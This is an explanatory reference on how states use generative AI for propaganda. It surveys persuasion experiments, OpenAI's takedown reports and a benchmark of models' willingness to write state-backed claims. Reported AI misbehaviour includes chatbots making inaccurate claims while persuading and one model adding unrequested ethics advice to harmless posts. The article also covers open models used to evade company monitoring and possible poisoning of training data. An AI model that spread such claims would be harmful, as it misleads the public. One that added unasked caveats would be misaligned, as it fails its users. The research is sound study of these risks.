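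| Model access | AI companies impose stricter rules on who may use their models and how | Models that are already public remain available |
| Content dissemination | Platforms and AI companies work together to identify AI-written posts | Some platforms will not take part, and encrypted channels are hard to check |
| Belief formation | Institutions run media literacy campaigns | People may also come to distrust accurate reporting |

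Musser's results suggest that restricting access to language models will do little on its own. Disrupting dissemination looks more promising, because a campaign needs accounts or websites whether a person or a model writes its text, and investigators can look for those without knowing which wrote it.

Platforms also got some of their leads from the US government, which cut back this work in 2025. NBC Connecticut reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, saying this would free resources for more pressing priorities. The task force had occasionally passed information to social media companies, according to Lawfare, which adds that Congress had already let funding lapse for the State Department's centre for exposing foreign propaganda. Later that year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said it was "refocusing"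 functions of its Foreign Malign Influence Center. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* describes this as part of an effort to remove redundant work, whereas Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls it the dismantling of the last government unit that tracked foreign interference.

### Does the text persuade readers?

Researchers could already test the forecast that AI would make propaganda more persuasive. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated how far they agreed with the main claims of four of the original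 articles without having read anything about them. They then read articles on the other two topics, some original and some written by GPT-3, and rated their agreement with the main claims on those topics.

| What respondents had read | Share agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
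| GPT-3 articles from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompts | 52.7% |

The unedited GPT-3 articles did slightly worse than the real propaganda. Discarding the two failures, or improving the prompts, made the difference statistically insignificant. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers identified the "best" articles by their results in the same survey. A propagandist would have to pretest the articles to know which to choose. There were also three GPT-3 articles per topic to choose from, but not three pieces of real propaganda.

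The 23-point jump for real propaganda probably also overstates the effect of a single article outside a survey. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Most people have no settled view on that, so they have little reason to disagree just after reading an article that asserts it. The comparison between human and machine text is more reliable, since both had this advantage. The machine text came from a model far weaker than those available in 2026.

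The Russia-linked website DCWeekly provided a test of AI-written propaganda outside the laboratory. It posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and helped spread false stories about Ukraine, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until September 2023 it copied articles, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From 20 September it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators left traces of their instructions in some published text, including a note that one article favoured Republicans and Trump.

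*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after its switch to AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The study used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. But the study had no similar site without AI for comparison, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

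The site also drew on a wider range of sources and ran more stories about guns, crime and international news. Wack and colleagues cite a rise in a statistical measure of topic diversity, from 0.29 to 0.45, as further evidence of breadth. However, the measure averages how mixed the topics were within each article, so it is weaker evidence of variety across the whole site.

They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims, the older articles slightly but not significantly more. Readers found the website equally credible in both cases. With only 20 articles, the study could easily have missed a small loss of persuasiveness.

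DCWeekly doesn't fit the cost calculation very well, since it had been copying its articles and had few writers to replace. Copying was already cheap, but it limited the operators to outlets that shared their slant. With a model, they could take an article from a mainstream source and add the slant themselves. The operation wanted to spread false stories that people had carefully crafted, and the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look genuine enough to carry them.

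### Persuasion by chatbot

Conversation was the most novel tactic in the 2023 forecast, and the evidence that it persuades people is now strong, at least in surveys. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

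Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. These gains were about three or four points on the scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Personalisation mattered much less than the forecast suggested. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

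The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operation could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might monitor it, which bears directly on Musser's argument about open models.

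Chatbots have since overtaken ordinary political advertising in this kind of test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but the advertising figure there came from an earlier study because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the video. Telling the chatbots to use facts gave no overall advantage; it helped some models but made OpenAI's less persuasive. The reason chatbots persuade is therefore less settled than the British experiments suggested.

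### From a survey to a real campaign

All of these experiments paid people for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier study by the same Yale group (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), measured how many people would talk to a political chatbot at all. The researchers advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, less than 1%.

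The researchers nevertheless estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. That comparison depends heavily on their assumption that a video keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from their 12 experts, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14% for video, and everything else unchanged, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour chatbots, and conclude that advertising is much easier to scale.

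A covert operation's accounts can reply to people who are already arguing online, so it doesn't need volunteers. Hiding that the accounts are run by AI might not make them less persuasive, because in one of the Yale experiments a chatbot that claimed to be human was as persuasive as one that said it was an AI. But the operation would need many convincing accounts and would have to keep them running while platforms tried to remove them. Its targets would also see replies from people who disagreed, which the survey participants did not.

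Surveys may also underestimate some effects. Participants read one or two articles or had a short conversation, whereas a campaign can repeat a claim for months. Some operations aim to distract people from an awkward story, which a question about agreement cannot measure. More importantly, these studies recorded opinions, not behaviour, so they contain no measure of effectiveness in the American sense. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" about the minimum wage may still vote as before.

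Evidence from real campaigns is sparse and mixed. The 2023 forecast cites a study of Americans on Twitter in late 2017, which found that interacting with accounts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake personas, had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. It also treats the KGB's AIDS story as a case of traceable impact, because 27% of African Americans in a 2005 study still believed it. That is weak evidence of the KGB's influence, since the belief could have had other sources, including the US government's record of abusive medical research on Black Americans.

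A better example is from 2016, years before ChatGPT existed, when the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The campaign changed what people did, since according to Goldstein and colleagues the protests would not have happened without it.

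## What have states done with generative AI, and how far has it reached?

Most public evidence about how states use generative AI comes from the companies that sell the technology. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) named five operations whose accounts the company had closed in the previous three months.

Two of the five operations came from Russia. The people behind Bad Grammar, who worked mainly on Telegram, used OpenAI's models to debug a Telegram bot and write short political comments in Russian and English. Those behind Doppelganger used them to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles for their own websites, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, used the models to research social media activity, write posts in several languages and debug code. The International Union of Virtual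 Media, an Iranian operation, generated and translated long articles for its website. STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth operation, generating articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites.

All five also posted material that wasn't AI-generated, such as text written by people and memes copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some operators published the models' refusal messages by mistake.

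OpenAI measured the operations' reach on the Breakout Scale, which records how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he investigated influence operations for OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own community |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or one platform with some spread |
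| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences |
| 4 | News media outside social media carry the story |
| 5 | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person responds to it or repeats it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence |

None of the five scored above 2. Nimmo told NPR that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not help them distribute the results credibly.

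By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 "operations and deceptive networks" that year, according to its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). That total covers more than influence operations, so it does not show a sudden surge in propaganda. Two years later, OpenAI's running total of covert influence operations was only 30.

### From fake comments to a fake institute

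Later disclosures showed operators using ChatGPT for office work as well as propaganda. Sneer Review, an operation that probably originated in China, used it to write both posts and the replies to them, so that the posts seemed to attract real discussion. In one case the operators generated comments criticizing a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming the game had met widespread backlash. According to KPBS (2025), they also had ChatGPT write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation.

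OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more campaigns that probably came from China. The operators of the first likely worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they posted comments and comic strips on X that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. They also requested code to automate logins and had ChatGPT polish a report on building believable Facebook personas and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI's models refused their requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

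The second campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but nothing Chinese. OpenAI linked their accounts to others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, partly because both groups had quoted the same unrelated user's post within hours of each other. OpenAI was a target and has an interest in how the public sees data centres, so it is not a neutral source. But it reported little effect, rating the activity Category 1 and finding little or no engagement with most posts.

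In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a more elaborate Russian operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to such experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

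ChatGPT wrote none of those articles. The operators used it mainly for social media posts promoting the site, and told it to remove signs that they were Russian. They also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of the findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

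### Dark Clark and the Peruvian schools

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that got further. OpenAI named the Russian one Dark Clark. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence local politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

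The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. The reports were very useful to investigators because they described work the operators had done without ChatGPT.

Part of that work was a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its operators posed as an invented woman, Mia Clark, to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. Antoniuk (2026)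 reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the material seems to have been original research by these employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

The widest-reaching episode began in Peru in May 2026. The operators said they had emailed schools from a fake address, posing as Lima's regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, though some Ukrainians admire him for seeking independence. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. One Polish report prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering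 the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

That response explains the Category 5 rating, OpenAI's first. The scale measures the furthest point a story reaches, not how many people believe it, so one politician's remark can be enough. The schools' behaviour is arguably more impressive, if the operators' account is accurate. OpenAI found the press stories, and a Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. But the claim that a fake email caused it comes from the operators, who also took credit for things they had not done.

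They used ChatGPT to make some forgeries, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

OpenAI did not say who was responsible, but pointed to possible links with Politology, a network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for activities others had already linked to it, such as a false story that Argentina's President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They may have belonged to the network or been boasting about somebody else's work.

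The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US–Iran conflict and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a firm working for hire, but could not identify it.

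### Which jobs AI has done

The sorting of OpenAI's cases below into the seven phases of US doctrine is this reference's own, not OpenAI's. Some cases fit only loosely because the operators were not following an American manual.

| Phase | Disclosed uses of ChatGPT or OpenAI's other models |
|---|---|
| Planning | Editing a strategy for building Facebook accounts and avoiding detection |
| Target audience analysis | Researching public social media activity |
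| Series development | Creating a post, its replies and a follow-up article on the same theme |
| Product development and design | Writing and translating comments and articles; making cartoons and forged documents |
| Approval | None in the cases above |
| Production, distribution and dissemination | Debugging a Telegram bot; automating logins; writing pitches to editors |
| Assessment | Summarising channels' activity; writing work reports and a performance review |

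Operators have therefore used AI in nearly every phase, although the best-documented uses are still writing and translation. The assessment row is less impressive than it looks, because a report to a superior may list or exaggerate what the staff did without any measure of effectiveness.

### Did AI produce the reach?

In November 2025 two Graphika analysts compared the predictions of 2023 with well-documented campaigns. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) concluded that AI had made operations faster and larger, but that their content remained poor and few real users engaged with it. The analysts found bad grammar, stiff artificial newsreaders and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. They thought researchers had largely overstated how sophisticated these campaigns would become.

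AI increased the output of a Chinese network called Falsos Amigos, for example, without making its deception much better. The network's 11 websites and 16 social media accounts published AI summaries and translations of articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The operators wanted to hide where the articles came from, but some of the images still displayed CGTN's logo.

The prediction about influence for hire has held up well. Both STOIC and the Chinese contractor fit it, and the firm behind Bogus Bylines probably does too. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also suspect that a commercial firm runs accounts linked to Sneer Review, because the accounts post both for and against China.

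The finding of low reach is uncertain. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Graphika's analysts discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. Bots may have supplied many of the views, but people also watch without commenting, and public view counts don't distinguish bots from people. Clumsy campaigns are also easier to catch, so exposed operations probably make the average campaign look less effective than it is.

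Dark Clark came to light eleven months later and reached much further, but it does little to support the 2023 predictions about AI. The operators spread their story by impersonating an official and exploiting an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. They also got newspapers to carry it, as the KGB had with its AIDS story. None of this required a language model. OpenAI said that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

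In Bogus Bylines, the same operators used the same AI tool for articles and for batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which drew little response, Category 2. The difference suggests that getting into an established outlet mattered more than having AI-written text, though the comparison is imperfect because long articles and short comments differ in other ways.

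AI may still have been necessary for the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. One of the outlets, the community section of Daily Kos, is poor evidence for this because anyone can post there without review. Middle East Monitor is better evidence because it published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. AI probably got the Iranian articles up to a publishable standard, and the outlets supplied the readers. There is little sign that AI contributed even that much to Dark Clark.

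### What the companies cannot see

An AI company sees only what people do with its own services. The Russian operators of a campaign called Stop News also used other companies' tools to make videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). Dark Clark's operators could likewise have used another model to write the email to Peruvian schools without OpenAI knowing. In July 2026, researchers found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, though the researchers did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

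A company may not recognise when its own service is being misused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an operation.

Open models are even harder to monitor. The security firm Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that CopyCop, which set up more than 200 websites that year, was running its own modified versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. CopyCop also shows how much assessments of reach depend on the measure used. Its posts got minimal engagement, but the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference said the operation had achieved very high visibility.

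Leaked documents can reveal activity that companies miss, but they often describe plans. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with alleged links to the military, describe an AI system that collects data, profiles users and writes messages tailored to them on a large scale. Such a system would come close to the personalised persuasion that researchers predicted in 2023. But as of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that used it.

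Two documents reported by The Intercept also list technology that the US military wanted, without showing what it went on to buy or use. In the first, reported in October 2024, US special operations forces sought technology to create convincing online personas, complete with photographs, video and sound. In the second, reported in August 2025, US Special Operations Command sought systems of cooperating AI agents to expand its influence operations.

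### How readily models write state propaganda

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models directly by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets.

Their software collects about a million articles and posts a week and extracts claims that would do serious harm if many people believed them. It discards any that an automated fact-check labels true, then samples 50 of the rest. The researchers prompt every model with each claim in four ways, from a plain request for a post to a scenario in which the model plays a news influencer. None of the prompts mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A second AI model then classifies each response by whether it repeated the claim at full strength, made it worse, weakened it or left it out. Its classifications matched those of human judges on the main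 result 92.3% of the time.

Quelle and colleagues count a model as complying if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. As controls, they used harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and well-founded criticisms of China. The table shows compliance rates for seven of the models.

| Model (company) | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
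|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The controls affect how to interpret the scores in the first column. Claude Haiku has the best score partly because it is cautious about political posts in general. It often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics to harmless facts, and the judge counted this as weakening them. Kimi's low score may partly reflect censorship, since its compliance also fell sharply for criticisms of China. Its provider blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could answer.

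Models also differed in what they did once they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim worse and weakened 35% of them. The three Ministral models added invented details or otherwise strengthened the claim in more than 60% of their responses. Model size did not explain the differences. Plain requests worked best, so an operator may not need an elaborate story to get a model's help.

A propagandist can choose the most compliant model, so the scores of the most compliant models matter more than the average across all 17. The study covers only requests in English, so it probably understates compliance in other languages. It also tests only whether models will write a post, and the disclosed campaigns suggest that getting people to read one is harder than producing it.

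### Models as targets

States can also influence what AI models tell everyone else. Where a government controls the press, much of the online text in the national language may favour that government, and models learn from this text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight et al., 2026, *Nature*) presents evidence of this effect. According to Quelle and colleagues' summary, models rate governments more favourably when asked in the national language of countries with tighter media control, and the bias comes through the training data.

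A government that censors newspapers to control its own citizens may affect chatbots without trying to. The Pravda network, whose Bulgarian activity Jacob and Angelov studied, may be doing so deliberately. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some analysts think it meant them for AI training data and chatbots as much as for human readers. If they are right, counting the sites' visitors would miss much of the intended audience. But the volume of articles does not prove that intention, and researchers would still have to show that chatbots repeat the claims and that users believe them.
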